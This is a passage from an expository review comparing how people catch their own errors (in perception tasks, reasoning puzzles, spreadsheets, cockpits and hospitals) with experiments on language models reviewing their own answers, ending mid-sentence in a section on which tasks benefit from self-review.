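Here δ is the strength of the evidence for the right answer and c dW is random noise. The person gives the right answer if v reaches a threshold θ and the wrong answer if it reaches −θ. Her first-pass accuracy is 1/(1 + e^(−2δθ/c²)), so a lower threshold makes her faster but less accurate.

Suppose the evidence keeps accumulating for a time T after she responds, and she changes her answer if the total has changed sign by then. After an error, the total starts at −θ and averages −θ + δT by the end of that time. After a right answer, it starts at θ and averages θ + δT. The total therefore tends to drift back towards zero after an error and further from zero after a right answer.

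With δ, θ, c and T all equal to 1, her first-pass accuracy is 88%. She then fixes 50% of her errors and makes about 2% of her right answers wrong, which brings her to 92%. If the evidence is much weaker, with δ = 0.2, the same way of checking barely helps: she starts at 60%, fixes 21% of her errors, makes 12% of her right answers wrong and ends at 61%.

Yeung and Summerfield report that when people do simple tasks under time pressure, they usually know when they have made a mistake. In difficult perceptual judgments, they are sometimes unsure whether they were right but rarely certain that they were wrong. People also detect fewer errors when the signal appears only briefly, as one would expect if detection depends on continuing to process the signal.

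In an experiment by Resulaj and colleagues, which Yeung and Summerfield describe, people moved a handle towards one of two targets to show which way a cloud of dots was drifting. The dots disappeared as soon as the handle moved, but people sometimes changed course on the way, more often from the wrong target to the right one than the reverse. They made these changes using information that had reached their eyes before they moved.

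All this depends on the evidence pointing to the right answer when the person has time to use it. If she has misunderstood the rule, δ is negative and further processing makes her more confident in her error.

### Slips that people miss

Maylor, Rabbitt and Connolly (1989) studied the effects of alcohol and practice in *Rate of processing and judgment of response speed*. They asked 20 people to press an extra key after any response they considered both fast and accurate. People marked 1,947 of their 7,490 correct responses, or 26%, but only 8 of their 510 errors. If they had been unable to tell errors from correct responses, they would have marked about 130 errors. Errors were faster on average than unmarked correct responses, so slowness does not explain why people left almost all their errors unmarked. Ten of the 20 drank alcohol before their second session. The alcohol slowed their responses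 by about 40 ms but did not change how many they marked.

Kirschner and colleagues designed a harder task to produce errors that people did not notice. In the task, 63 people each completed 1,000 trials, pressing one button for numbers below 55 and another for numbers above 55. They had to press a third button if the number was 49 or 62, or if it repeated the previous number. After every response, they judged whether it had been right. They made errors on 12.7% of trials and noticed only 58% of those errors.

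The researchers needed plenty of unnoticed errors to study, so the remaining 42% is not an estimate of how often people miss slips in general. Some of those errors may not have been pure slips, because a person who forgets the rule about 62 will see nothing wrong with treating it as an ordinary number. But the result does show that people don't automatically notice every time they press the wrong button.

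People in this experiment also doubted many of their correct responses. They classified 92.7% of them as correct and took the other 7.3% for errors. (The paper gives 7.3% as a rate for erroneous responses, which contradicts its figure of 42% and is probably a slip.) At these average rates, a person would report 138 errors in 1,000 trials, but 64 of those responses would have been correct. If she changed all 138, she would fix at most 74 errors and make 64 correct responses wrong.

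Kirschner and colleagues found that people slowed down by about 12 ms after errors they had noticed, but not after errors they had missed. Slowing down does not necessarily make the next response more accurate. Jentzsch and Dudschig, whose work Vidal and colleagues review, found that people were less accurate after an error if the next signal came quickly, and tended to be more accurate if it came later. One explanation is that an error briefly captures people's attention before they become more careful. In fast work, one error can therefore help cause another, even if the person notices the first.

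Noticing an error is also useless if the person cannot correct it. Vidal and colleagues describe a 1985 collision between two trains near Flaujac, France, that killed 35 people. A traffic controller had sent one train onto a single track while the other was still on it. He realised his error almost immediately but had no way to contact the driver.

### Speech and typing

Speakers often correct themselves, but they leave many errors uncorrected. For *Monitoring and Self-Repair in Speech* (1983), the psycholinguist Willem Levelt asked people to describe patterns of coloured dots and collected 959 of their self-repairs. In a typical repair, the speaker breaks off, perhaps says "uh" or "sorry", and then supplies the correction. Speakers corrected only 46% of their colour-naming errors.

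That figure is a lower bound on detection, because speakers may notice a slip but leave it uncorrected if the listener will understand anyway. People also correct some errors before saying them aloud. In *Covert Formulation and Editing of Anomalies in Speech Production* (1982), Motley, Camden and Baars had people read pairs of words that primed them to swap the initial sounds of the next pair. When the swap would have produced a taboo phrase, people's skin conductance, a measure of arousal, rose even if they said the words correctly. They had apparently registered the taboo phrase and suppressed it, which resembles a partial error in a button-pressing task.

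In a 1986 review of research on transcription typing, Timothy Salthouse reported that typists detect between 40% and 70% of their errors without looking at what they have typed. They detect more when they can see the screen. In *Frontal Theta Band Oscillations Predict Error Correction and Post Error Slowing*, Kalfaoğlu, Stafford and Milne report that frontal theta, a slow rhythm of brain activity over the front of the head, predicts both error correction and slowing after errors.

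Logan and Crump (2010), in *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists*, had typists use a program that secretly corrected some of their errors and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. The typists slowed down after their real errors, even when the screen showed the right word, but not after inserted ones. When asked who was responsible, however, most typists took credit for the program's corrections and accepted its errors as their own. Around 20% noticed nothing unusual even when asked directly, according to National Geographic's *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing*.

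So a person can detect her errors and still report them wrongly. The typists monitored their typing better than their reports suggested, but measuring only their pauses would have overestimated how much they consciously knew. A language model that fails to report an error could likewise have detected it.

### Wrong answers that feel right

People appear to be much worse at catching their own errors in reasoning. The best-known example is the bat-and-ball problem, which the psychologist Shane Frederick popularized. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the price of the bat is $1.00 more than that of the ball. People have to work out what the ball costs.

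Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Daniel Kahneman reports in *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice* (2003) that 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got it wrong.

These students could have checked the answer with one addition, but they had no reason to. The committee's early votes are for 10 cents, and so are many of the later ones, unless the person goes back to the question and works with the words "more than".

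People who give the wrong answer may still feel some unease. De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013), in *Bats, Balls, and Substitution Sensitivity*, compared the bat-and-ball problem with an easy version that states the price of one item. People who got the original wrong were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the easy version. They seem to have sensed that something was wrong, but not strongly enough to find the error or even look for it. However, they might also have been less confident just because the original looked harder.

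In *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition*, Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011) asked people to give the first answer that came to mind, rate how right it felt, and then take as long as they liked to reconsider it before giving a final answer. When the first answer felt less right, people spent longer reconsidering it and were more likely to change it. This is monitoring and control in Nelson and Narens's sense. But the feeling depended partly on how easily the answer had come to mind, and wrong answers can come to mind very easily, so people could feel little need to reconsider a wrong answer.

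Bago and De Neys used this two-response design in *Fast Logic?* (2017) to see how often reconsidering turns a wrong answer into a right one. Some problems set logic against common knowledge. For example, "All mammals breathe air; cats breathe air; therefore cats are mammals" has a true conclusion that does not follow from the premises. Others set a stereotype against the make-up of a group, for example by describing a creative person from a group of 995 accountants and 5 street musicians. To stop people from deliberating before their first answer, Bago and De Neys sometimes imposed a deadline and sometimes made them keep a pattern in memory.

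Some wrong answers became right, but most stayed wrong. People who ended with the right answer had usually given it the first time. The scoring of the stereotype problems is debatable, because if a description fits musicians more than 199 times as often as accountants, the person is more likely to be a musician despite the numbers in this example. This issue does not affect the logic problems.

The pattern also appeared with the bat-and-ball problem. In the seven studies in *The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019), many of the people who solved the problem after deliberating had already solved it under time pressure. If Bago and De Neys are right, good reasoners often succeed because their first answer is correct, and correcting errors contributes less to their success than it seems to. Psychologists had often assumed that good reasoners start with the same wrong intuition as everyone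 else and then correct it. However, stating a first answer could make people reluctant to abandon it, so the design may understate how often people correct an intuition they haven't stated.

People do better in some other settings. When Tao and colleagues asked people to reconsider their maths answers, 17% of which were wrong, scores rose by 5 percentage points. The participants therefore corrected at least 29% of their errors, and more if they also changed any right answers to wrong ones. In *Counterfactual Thinking and the First Instinct Fallacy* (2005), Kruger, Wirtz and Miller examined the eraser marks on 1,561 psychology exams. Of the changes students made, 51% were from wrong to right and 25% from right to wrong, while most of the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. These figures don't show what share of their errors students corrected, because errors they never revisited left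 no eraser marks.

In *Cognitive flexibility*, people answered, got feedback and answered again. The second answer was right after 40% of wrong first answers (the fix rate) and wrong after 22% of right ones (the break rate). Accuracy rose from 59% to 64%, and at those rates it would level off at about 65% over repeated rounds. Wrong answers sometimes got positive feedback, which made people less likely to fix them, so the rates reflect the quality of the feedback as well as people's ability to use it.

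### What hints and warnings can do

*The Formation and Revision of Intuitions* (Meyer and Frederick, 2023) reports 59 studies, mostly on the bat-and-ball problem and close variants, with a total of 72,310 participants. Meyer and Frederick tried many ways of getting people to reflect, to test whether they would then correct their wrong answers, but people often kept the wrong intuitive answer. Many upheld it even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it, especially when it was close to the right answer.

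A person who changes her answer after a warning probably knew how to solve the problem but failed to use that knowledge, so prompting her to check her answer helps. People who still answer 10 cents after seeing the arithmetic have received very clear external feedback but have trouble using it. They may be reading the question as if the bat cost $1.00. If so, 10 cents is the right answer to the question they think they are answering, and each check confirms it.

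These results are another case in which people fail to correct an error in a subject they understand. A fair objection is that Frederick chose the bat-and-ball problem because people get it wrong, so it is weak evidence of how they handle ordinary errors. The same objection applies to many of the odd questions that became famous because models fail them.

### Slips and mistakes in the same task

Button-pressing and brainteasers differ in many ways, so it is useful that Carl Martin Allwood's *Error Detection Processes in Statistical Problem Solving* (1984) finds the contrast within a single task. Allwood asked students to think aloud while they solved statistics problems, then examined when they stopped to evaluate their work and which errors they found.

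Sometimes students suddenly realised that a particular step was wrong. At other times they noticed only that something looked odd, such as a surprisingly large result, and had to search for the cause. They also made routine checks without suspecting an error. They found errors in carrying out a step, such as a miscalculation, much more readily than errors in choosing the method. They were also poor at noticing that they had left out a step.

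This is probably because each kind of error leaves different evidence. When the student miscalculates, she still knows the right procedure and can check her answer against it. When she chooses the wrong formula, her answer matches what she intended, so she needs another standard to discover the error, such as a rough idea of how large the answer should be. Reason's junior doctor is in the same position. An omitted step leaves nothing on the page to check.

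The evidence that people notice their own errors is therefore strong for slips, particularly when people have time to finish processing what they saw, and weak for mistakes. Comparing people's slips with a model's false beliefs is unfair, because slips are the errors people catch best, and people also tend to miss their own false beliefs. It would be fairer to compare people's slips with a model's errors from unlucky sampling, and people's mistakes with the wrong answers that the model rates as most probable. Human performance on mistakes is a much lower standard, though a model will not necessarily meet it.

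### Who people think made the argument

If people tend to miss an error because it fits their own intentions, they might find it more easily when they believe someone else made it. Testing this requires showing people their own work without letting them recognise it. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues developed a suitable technique while studying whether people notice when they don't get what they chose.

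In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials, or 26% including those in which they later claimed to have suspected something. In the other trials, they generally explained why they preferred the face they had turned down, sometimes by pointing to features that the face they had chosen did not have. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

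People also lose track of choices and opinions that may matter more to them than their preferences for strangers' faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010), 180 shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas. The researchers then secretly switched the products, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave 160 people a survey about moral principles and current issues, then used a trick with the survey form to reverse the meaning of two statements people had already rated. When discussing their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original position.

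Choice blindness studies do not directly measure self-correction, because the participants made no error of their own. The studies resemble experiments in which researchers plant an error in a model's output to see whether the model objects. Politeness may explain some of the results, since accusing an experimenter of handing over the wrong photograph is awkward. Still, participants fluently gave reasons for choices they had not made, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply read their self-reports from an internal record.

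Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, applied the technique to arguments. People solved a series of short logic problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They could change their answers while writing, but mostly kept them. They then evaluated answers and arguments that the researchers said came from other participants. For one problem, the researchers attributed the person's own answer and argument to someone else and presented a different answer as the person's own.

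Many people noticed the switch. Among those who did not, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument, which they had written a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been invalid than if it had been valid.

People who missed the switch rejected invalid arguments more often than valid ones, which suggests that they were able to find the flaw but had not applied that ability to their own reasoning. Because the switch made them judge what they took to be a stranger's argument while defending an answer they took to be their own, they might have rejected the argument only because it disagreed with that answer. But disagreement alone should have led them to reject valid and invalid arguments about equally often. The results leave out people who spotted the switch, who may be more careful reasoners in general, so the 56% and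 58% rates may not apply to everyone. Language models show a similar authorship effect, which a later section describes.

Trouche and colleagues call this selective laziness. Hugo Mercier, one of the four researchers, thinks it makes sense if people mostly reason together. Someone who offers a weak argument can wait for others to object and then improve it, which takes less effort than anticipating every objection alone. In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) gave individuals and groups a well-known logic puzzle in which people decide which of four cards they must turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of 32 students working alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of 20 groups of five or six students. A group is more likely to include someone who starts with the right answer, but at 9% per person, only about 40% of groups would. The other successful groups had to work out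 the answer by arguing.

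## How often people catch errors at work

Most people at work have colleagues, checklists or alarms that can reveal errors they would never have found themselves. Field studies give some idea of how much these safeguards help, but few measure how many errors people catch on their own.

### Spreadsheets and software

Panko (2016) reports in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* that people make errors in about 1% to 5% of simple but nontrivial actions, such as doing a calculation or writing a line of code. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people who built spreadsheets alone left errors in an average of 3.9% of cells. They had presumably corrected some slips as they worked, so this figure is closer to the rate of errors that remain after correction than to the rate at which people first make them.

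Even a small error rate per cell means that most large spreadsheets will contain an error. If a total depends on 100 cells and each has an independent 3.9% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is about 2%. Inspectors spent several days on each of 85 spreadsheets that organisations were using and found errors in 94% of them.

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. Across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people who inspected a spreadsheet found an average of 60% of its errors. A person reviewing computer code alone finds only 20% to 40% of its errors. Some errors are far harder to find than others. In one experiment that Panko describes, experienced developers looked for 14 planted errors. Three of the errors were each missed by more than 90% of the developers, and nobody found all 14.

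To test whether groups catch more errors, Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Students found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups. The improvement came entirely from pooling errors that members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had found earlier.

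If the three students' chances of finding each error had been independent, at least one of them would have found 95% of the errors (1 − 0.37³). The groups probably fell short because some errors were hard for everyone. For instance, we would expect groups to find 83% if each student had a 96% chance of finding any error in the easier half and a 30% chance of finding any in the harder half. Nearly all the groups' gain would then come from the harder half, where three people raise the chance of detection from 30% to 66%. Panko did find that groups helped most with the types of error that were hardest to detect.

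Someone who finds an error in a group's work may still have to convince the others. People who build spreadsheets together are good at removing errors that are obvious once someone points them out, but worse at removing errors that are hard to demonstrate.

Commercial software developers get much better results by checking repeatedly. According to Panko, they remove roughly 90% of a program's errors during development. A team inspection finds 60% to 80% of the errors, and the developers look for the rest in later testing, often by running the program on cases where they know the right answer. In 84 projects at 27 organisations, testing took 27% to 34% of development resources, and people on every project said they had spent too little time on it. Spreadsheet developers rarely do anything similar. Those in an unpublished study that Panko mentions doubted that their spreadsheets contained errors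 because they had spent "so much time" on testing, but they thought it would be crazy to spend 20% to 40% of their time on it.

These figures support the claim that much of people's error correction depends on their surroundings. A programmer who reviews code alone may understand it as well as one whose company inspects and tests everything, but far more of the errors will remain in the code.

### Misread situations

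Testing finds errors in a program because the output can differ from what the programmer expected. A person who has misread a situation often sees no such difference. Panko notes that people detect few omissions, especially those that result from misinterpreting the situation, citing David Woods's 1984 study of control-room operators. An operator who has misdiagnosed a fault is in the same position as the statistics students who chose the wrong formula, because she turns the valve she meant to turn, and the gauges may for some time behave as she expected.

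Pilots mostly discover omissions by chance, during routine checks of the aircraft's settings and performance. They discover wrong actions about equally often through such checks and by watching the immediate results of their actions. A forgotten action usually has no immediate result to watch. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes research in which pilots fairly often misread instruments or operated the wrong control, particularly when busy, because of the cockpit's layout. The pilots often detected these errors before they caused harm.

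### Errors on the flight deck

Airlines study such errors with line operations safety audits, in which trained observers record how crews detect and manage errors on routine flights. Nobody uses the records to punish the crew (Flight Safety Foundation, 2005). In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, Berman and Dismukes (2010) observed 60 flights by three airlines in a similar way and recorded 899 deviations from procedure, between one and 38 per flight. The crews caught only 18% of them. They caught more than 35% of deviations in the main operating procedures, but about 14% in checklist use and 6% in monitoring the flight.

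The 18% is not comparable with the 60% for spreadsheets, because some of the deviations were not errors. Pilots were supposed to make a call 1,000 feet before reaching each new altitude, and 137 times they made it late or not at all. Sometimes they may have reasonably decided that talking to air traffic control was more urgent. Configuring equipment wrongly is closer to an ordinary error, and the crews caught slightly more than half of the 62 cases.

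The overall figure combines errors that pilots caught themselves with errors that the other pilot caught. When Berman and Dismukes compared how well the two pilots checked each other, they found that captains caught 27.9% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, while first officers caught only 12.1% of those that captains made. They think that first officers find it hard to challenge a captain. Berman and Dismukes watched from seats behind the pilots and could not tell whether a pilot who said nothing had missed the error or had noticed it and kept quiet, so some of what looks like poor detection may be reluctance to speak.

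### Errors in hospitals

In the studies that count both caught and missed medication errors, hospital staff catch about half. In an analysis of 334 errors, staff caught half before they reached the patient. Nurses caught 85% of those, and pharmacists caught the rest. *Human factors in resuscitation* describes a simulated emergency involving a child, in which 9 of 125 medication orders specified the wrong dose and the team caught five of the nine before giving the drug.

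Many studies of nurses count only the errors that somebody caught. *Recovery from medical errors* (2006) covers 142 such errors in a coronary care unit. Nurses stopped 69% of them before they reached a patient and limited the harm from the others. These figures show how early nurses caught the errors, but not what share of all errors they caught.

For *Registered nurses are key to detecting, correcting, and preventing medical errors*, Ann Rogers and colleagues had 502 critical care nurses keep logbooks for 28 days. The nurses discovered 367 errors, mostly other people's, but caught only 12% of these before the error reached the patient. They also reported catching themselves in an error 350 times. Few field studies count how often people catch their own errors, though this count leaves out the errors the nurses missed.

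Doctors seem to catch more errors together than alone. In one laboratory study, experienced physicians worked through two intensive-care cases containing planted errors, and none detected more than half of them. Five teams given similar cases on their rounds corrected over 65% of the errors. But the teams also made 16 new errors during their discussions and corrected only nine of them.

How many errors people find also depends on whether they know there are errors to find. *Use of simulation to assess electronic health record safety* describes a test in which trainees had 10 minutes to review the record of a simulated intensive-care patient, without knowing that it contained 14 problems. The 38 trainees recognised an average of 41% of the problems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Is There a Role for EHR Simulation in Medical Training?*. Only 16% of the trainees recognised that the patient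 was receiving too much sedation.

People find more errors in a "room of errors", a training exercise in which they search for mistakes that instructors have staged. In *Room of errors simulation for improving patient safety knowledge*, eight teams of nursing students found 77% of the errors, though only one team reported that the patient's sheets were soiled with urine. Pharmacy staff found 70% in *A room of errors simulation to improve pharmacy operators' knowledge*. The tasks differ too much to show how much of the gap comes from telling people to search. But people are rarely warned that something is wrong in ordinary work, so these exercises probably overstate how much they would notice on a normal day.

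### Managing errors instead of preventing them

Amalberti and Wioland, who studied error in aviation, hold that skilled workers tolerate some errors and manage the consequences. Attention is limited, and a worker who tried to prevent every small error would have less left for following the situation as a whole. A pilot who skips a routine call to understand a complicated instruction from air traffic control may be using her attention well.

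If Amalberti and Wioland are right, experience should change what happens after an error more than it changes the number of errors. Some evidence fits this. Panko reproduces estimates from Swain and Guttman (1983) that novices make at most twice as many errors as people with more than six months' experience, and no more than they do when following a step-by-step procedure without much stress. The difference in recovery may be larger. Researchers who shadowed staff in a cardiothoracic intensive care unit found that the senior physician detected and recovered from 75% of errors. The resident, a doctor still in specialist training, detected 65% and corrected 61% of those, or about 40% of the total. However, the researchers followed only one senior physician, one resident and one student, for 10 hours.

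Other results fit Amalberti and Wioland's theory less well. Panko cites an experiment in which people with more spreadsheet experience inspected a spreadsheet faster but found no more of its errors. Amalberti and Wioland could answer that their theory concerns work in progress, where an expert sees an error's effects develop and knows which ones matter, whereas a finished spreadsheet doesn't change. A study of 30 trauma cases is harder to explain this way, because expertise showed in accuracy as well as in recovery. When experienced trauma physicians departed from the standard protocol, they made significantly fewer errors than junior residents did.

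In the randomised trial reported in *Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation*, instructors guided emergency medicine residents into making errors while they learned to read head scans. The residents who made more errors in training made fewer when they later read new scans. This is good evidence that errors help people learn, but the trial did not measure whether the residents had become better at catching their own errors.

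Amalberti and Wioland's theory is probably the best support from the field for comparing people and models by how well they recover from errors instead of by how accurate they are. If experts let harmless errors pass and stop the dangerous ones, a count of errors will make them look worse than they are. Nurses and doctors on bedside rounds appear to do something like this. In 26 recorded discussions, the teams caught 77% of the errors, and the ones they corrected were those that affected the patient's immediate care. But the strategy requires that errors be reversible, which a wrong injection is not, and that someone notice them in time, as when a pilot corrects a wrong altitude setting before the aircraft reaches that altitude.

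### When one check relies on another

Workers may tolerate an error, or check less carefully, because they expect a later check to catch it. The airlines that Berman and Dismukes studied had pilots set the controls from memory and then verify them with a checklist. In 48 cases, one or both pilots skipped all or part of the first step and set most of the controls while reading the checklist, which left one check where the airline thought it had two. Berman and Dismukes observe that many people find it hard to make themselves check something carefully twice in a short time.

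Even when pilots performed both steps, they sometimes saw what they expected to see. In 43 cases, they answered a checklist item without properly looking at what it referred to. One captain replied "Closed" to a question about the doors while looking down at his flight bag. A cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the error. Another captain looked straight at a switch and said it was on when it was off. On another flight, a first officer forgot to set the pressurisation system, and neither pilot noticed during the next two checklists, which both covered that panel.

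An alarm helps only if people interpret it correctly. Berman and Dismukes reconstruct a sequence of events much like the one that led to the crash of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 in August 2005. Maintenance staff had left the pressurisation selector on manual, and the pilots missed this in their checks before and after takeoff. When a horn sounded during the climb, the pilots knew it as the warning for a faulty takeoff configuration and probably forgot that it also warned of low cabin pressure, and they passed out from lack of oxygen.

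Two people who trust each other's checking can miss more errors than one careful person working alone. If two people each independently catch 60% of errors when they check carefully, together they miss 16%. If the second person checks carefully only half the time and otherwise accepts the first person's work, they miss 28%. If both check carefully only half the time and otherwise rely on each other, each catches 30% and together they miss 49%, compared with 40% for one careful person alone.

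Something similar happened in a hospital emergency department, where a psychiatrist misread a note in a patient's old chart. The final letter of "Lamictal", an anticonvulsant, looked like the number 1, so a dose of 200 mg became 1,200 mg. The psychiatrist copied the wrong dose onto a whiteboard, and the other doctors overlooked it. The nurse and the pharmacist both recognised that the dose was very large, and the nurse had to hand over an unusual number of pills, but neither questioned it. Staff discovered the overdose only after the patient developed a tremor. The nurse and pharmacist had enough information to suspect an error but didn't act on it, and the same may be true of the first officers who kept quiet.

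Good checkers therefore need more than close attention. *Strategies used by critical care nurses* lists eight ways nurses identify errors, including double-checking and knowing the patient, and nine ways they interrupt and correct them, such as persevering or bringing in another nurse or doctor. For flight crews, Berman and Dismukes recommend a technique used by one pilot, who pointed to each control as he read out its setting. This slowed him down and drew the other pilot's attention to it.

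### Errors that nobody noticed

Estimates of how often people catch errors depend heavily on who counts them. In the coronary care unit, observers found 86 recovered errors in 150 hours, while staff reports over 147 days added only 56 more. In a survey, 345 critical care nurses remembered recovering 18,578 errors in the past year, or about 54 each. The nurses who kept logbooks discovered errors at a rate of about 10 a year.

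The definition of an error matters as much. *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals* repeats a finding that nurses catch an average of 11 errors per surgical procedure. But according to Cardiovascular Business' *Study*, the observers of those procedures, which were heart operations, counted 200 potential errors or errors in progress and judged that only 78, about four per operation, had actually occurred. They also excluded errors that doctors or pharmacists caught.

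Observers, however careful they are, can't count errors that they and everyone else present missed. Panko thinks this is why people are so confident in their own checking, since they remember the errors they fixed but don't know how many remain. He mentions researchers who worried that drivers would press the wrong pedal too rarely for them to study it, but it happened about once an hour.

The number of missed errors can be estimated by having two people inspect the same work separately. If they find a and b errors, and m of these are the same, the total is roughly ab/m. For example, if one person finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 15. Together they have found 14 different errors, so about one remains. Panko regrets that nobody used this method when inspecting spreadsheets in actual use.

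The formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. In the earlier example, each student had a 96% chance of finding each of four easy errors and a 30% chance of finding each of four hard ones. Two students would together find about six of the eight errors. Their lists would mostly contain the same easy errors, so the formula would also give a total of about six, which would imply that they had missed almost nothing.

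## Experiments that ask models to review their answers

Researchers who test language models usually ask questions with known answers, so they can count all the errors a model misses, which nobody can do for a flight crew or a team of nurses. In the basic experiment, a model answers a question, the experimenters ask it to review its answer, and it answers again. They score both answers against a key and count how many wrong answers the model corrected and how many right answers it changed to wrong ones.

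Some experimenters ask for a written critique before the new answer, while others ask for the new answer straight away. Both methods test intrinsic self-correction as long as the model sees only the question, its own earlier text and the request to review. Several early experiments gave the model slightly more information, which changed the results a great deal.

### The early gains

Two methods published in 2023 made self-correction look promising. In Self-Refine, by Aman Madaan and colleagues, a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it, sometimes over several rounds. In Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, a model attempts a task, receives feedback such as software test results, and writes advice for its next attempt. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put Self-Refine's average gain at 20% across tasks but describe its gains in mathematical reasoning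 as modest.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some published gains depended on the answer key, including Reflexion's gains on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. After each attempt, the experimenters' program checked the key and stopped the review if the answer was right, so the model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran the reviews with and without the key on HotpotQA, GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

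| Model and questions | First answer | Review with the key | One review without it | Two reviews without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
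| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

Reitich used GPT-4's first drop on GSM8K to show that accuracy alone is a poor measure of how many wrong answers a model fixes and how many right answers it breaks. GPT-3.5's large drop on CommonSenseQA is easier to interpret, because even if the model fixed no errors, it must have broken about half of its right answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in these questions often look relevant, so that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards one of them.

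When the answer key was used to reject wrong answers, GPT-3.5 fixed 57% of its errors on the same questions. But each question has five options, so a model that crossed out each rejected option and guessed among the rest would fix half of its errors in two rounds.

The wording of the request also affected accuracy. Llama-2, an open model, dropped from 62.0% to 43.5% accuracy on GSM8K after one review when told that its answer might be right or wrong and asked to report any serious problems. It dropped only to 58.0% when asked to verify the answer and explain.

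Huang and colleagues found a different problem with one of Self-Refine's results, on a task in which a model has to write text using a given list of concepts. Madaan and colleagues had reported a rise in the score from 44.0% to 67.0%, but their request for a review explained the task more fully than their original request had. When Huang and colleagues wrote a better original request, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and reviewing its answer lowered the score to 75.1%.

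A review also uses extra computation, which might improve accuracy more if used another way. On GSM8K, copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers over two rounds reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. The debate took nine responses, and taking the majority answer from nine independent responses gave 88.2%.

### Finding an error and fixing it

If a review fails, the model may have missed the error or may have found it and been unable to fix it. Gladys Tyen and colleagues (2023) separated these possibilities by telling models where the error was. They found that models were poor at locating errors in a chain of reasoning but could often correct them when given the location.

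The weakness is therefore in detecting and locating errors. Similarly, people who answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem can do the addition that would show they are wrong, but see no reason to. Samanta and colleagues find the result unsurprising, because continuing from a correct partial solution requires only the abilities needed to solve the problem in the first place.

Ryo Kamoi and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* According to Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, the survey identifies reliable error detection as the recurring condition for successful self-correction. Stav and colleagues report that the survey also criticises earlier research for unfair evaluations and for set-ups that would be impractical outside the laboratory. The stopping rule that uses the answer key is both unfair and impractical,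 because someone who already has the correct answers doesn't need the model's.

Samanta and colleagues tried to make errors easier to locate. They had models write one reasoning step at a time, each a single observation, calculation or deduction. If an answer seemed wrong, the model had to identify the first faulty step. A program then discarded that step and everything after it, and had the model continue from the steps that remained. They tested eight open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-OSS families, with 3 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

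When the models had reasoned in separate steps, they chose to restart at or before the first error in 60–80% of cases, compared with 30–45% when they had reasoned in continuous text. A model that restarted from error-free steps was two to four times as likely to reach the right answer. But the location of the first error was based on the judgments of three other models, which all chose the same step only 51% of the time.

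When an oracle, a checker with access to the right answers, showed the models which answers were wrong, the method improved performance by 20–40%. When the models judged their own answers, they flagged 68% of the wrong ones but also 33% of the right ones. These models could detect errors, since random flagging would have flagged right and wrong answers equally often. Even so, repeated reviews made 10.9% of the right answers wrong and fixed only 6.2% of the wrong ones.

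Most of the damage came from reviews that ended without the model approving an answer. When a model judged an answer wrong but could not find a faulty step, 51% of the initially correct answers ended up wrong. When it used up all its attempts without approving an answer, the figure was 77%. Samanta and colleagues therefore programmed the system to restore the first answer in both cases. This produced a net gain without an oracle, though a smaller one than with an oracle, and it beat Self-Refine on every model except the smallest.

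In Nelson and Narens's terms, the models did the monitoring and the programmers supplied part of the control. The models could detect some errors but could not determine when to stop revising their answers.

### Tasks on which a review helps

Stav and colleagues asked in June 2026 which tasks benefit from intrinsic review. They expected gains on tasks where a model can check an answer against explicit conditions, such as satisfiability (SAT) puzzles. A SAT puzzle lists conditions such as "A is true or B is false", and the solver must choose true or false for every letter so that all the conditions hold. Checking a proposed solution is easy even when finding one is very hard.

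They also used open-ended questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge. They report fixes and breaks as shares of all questions, which convert into these rates:

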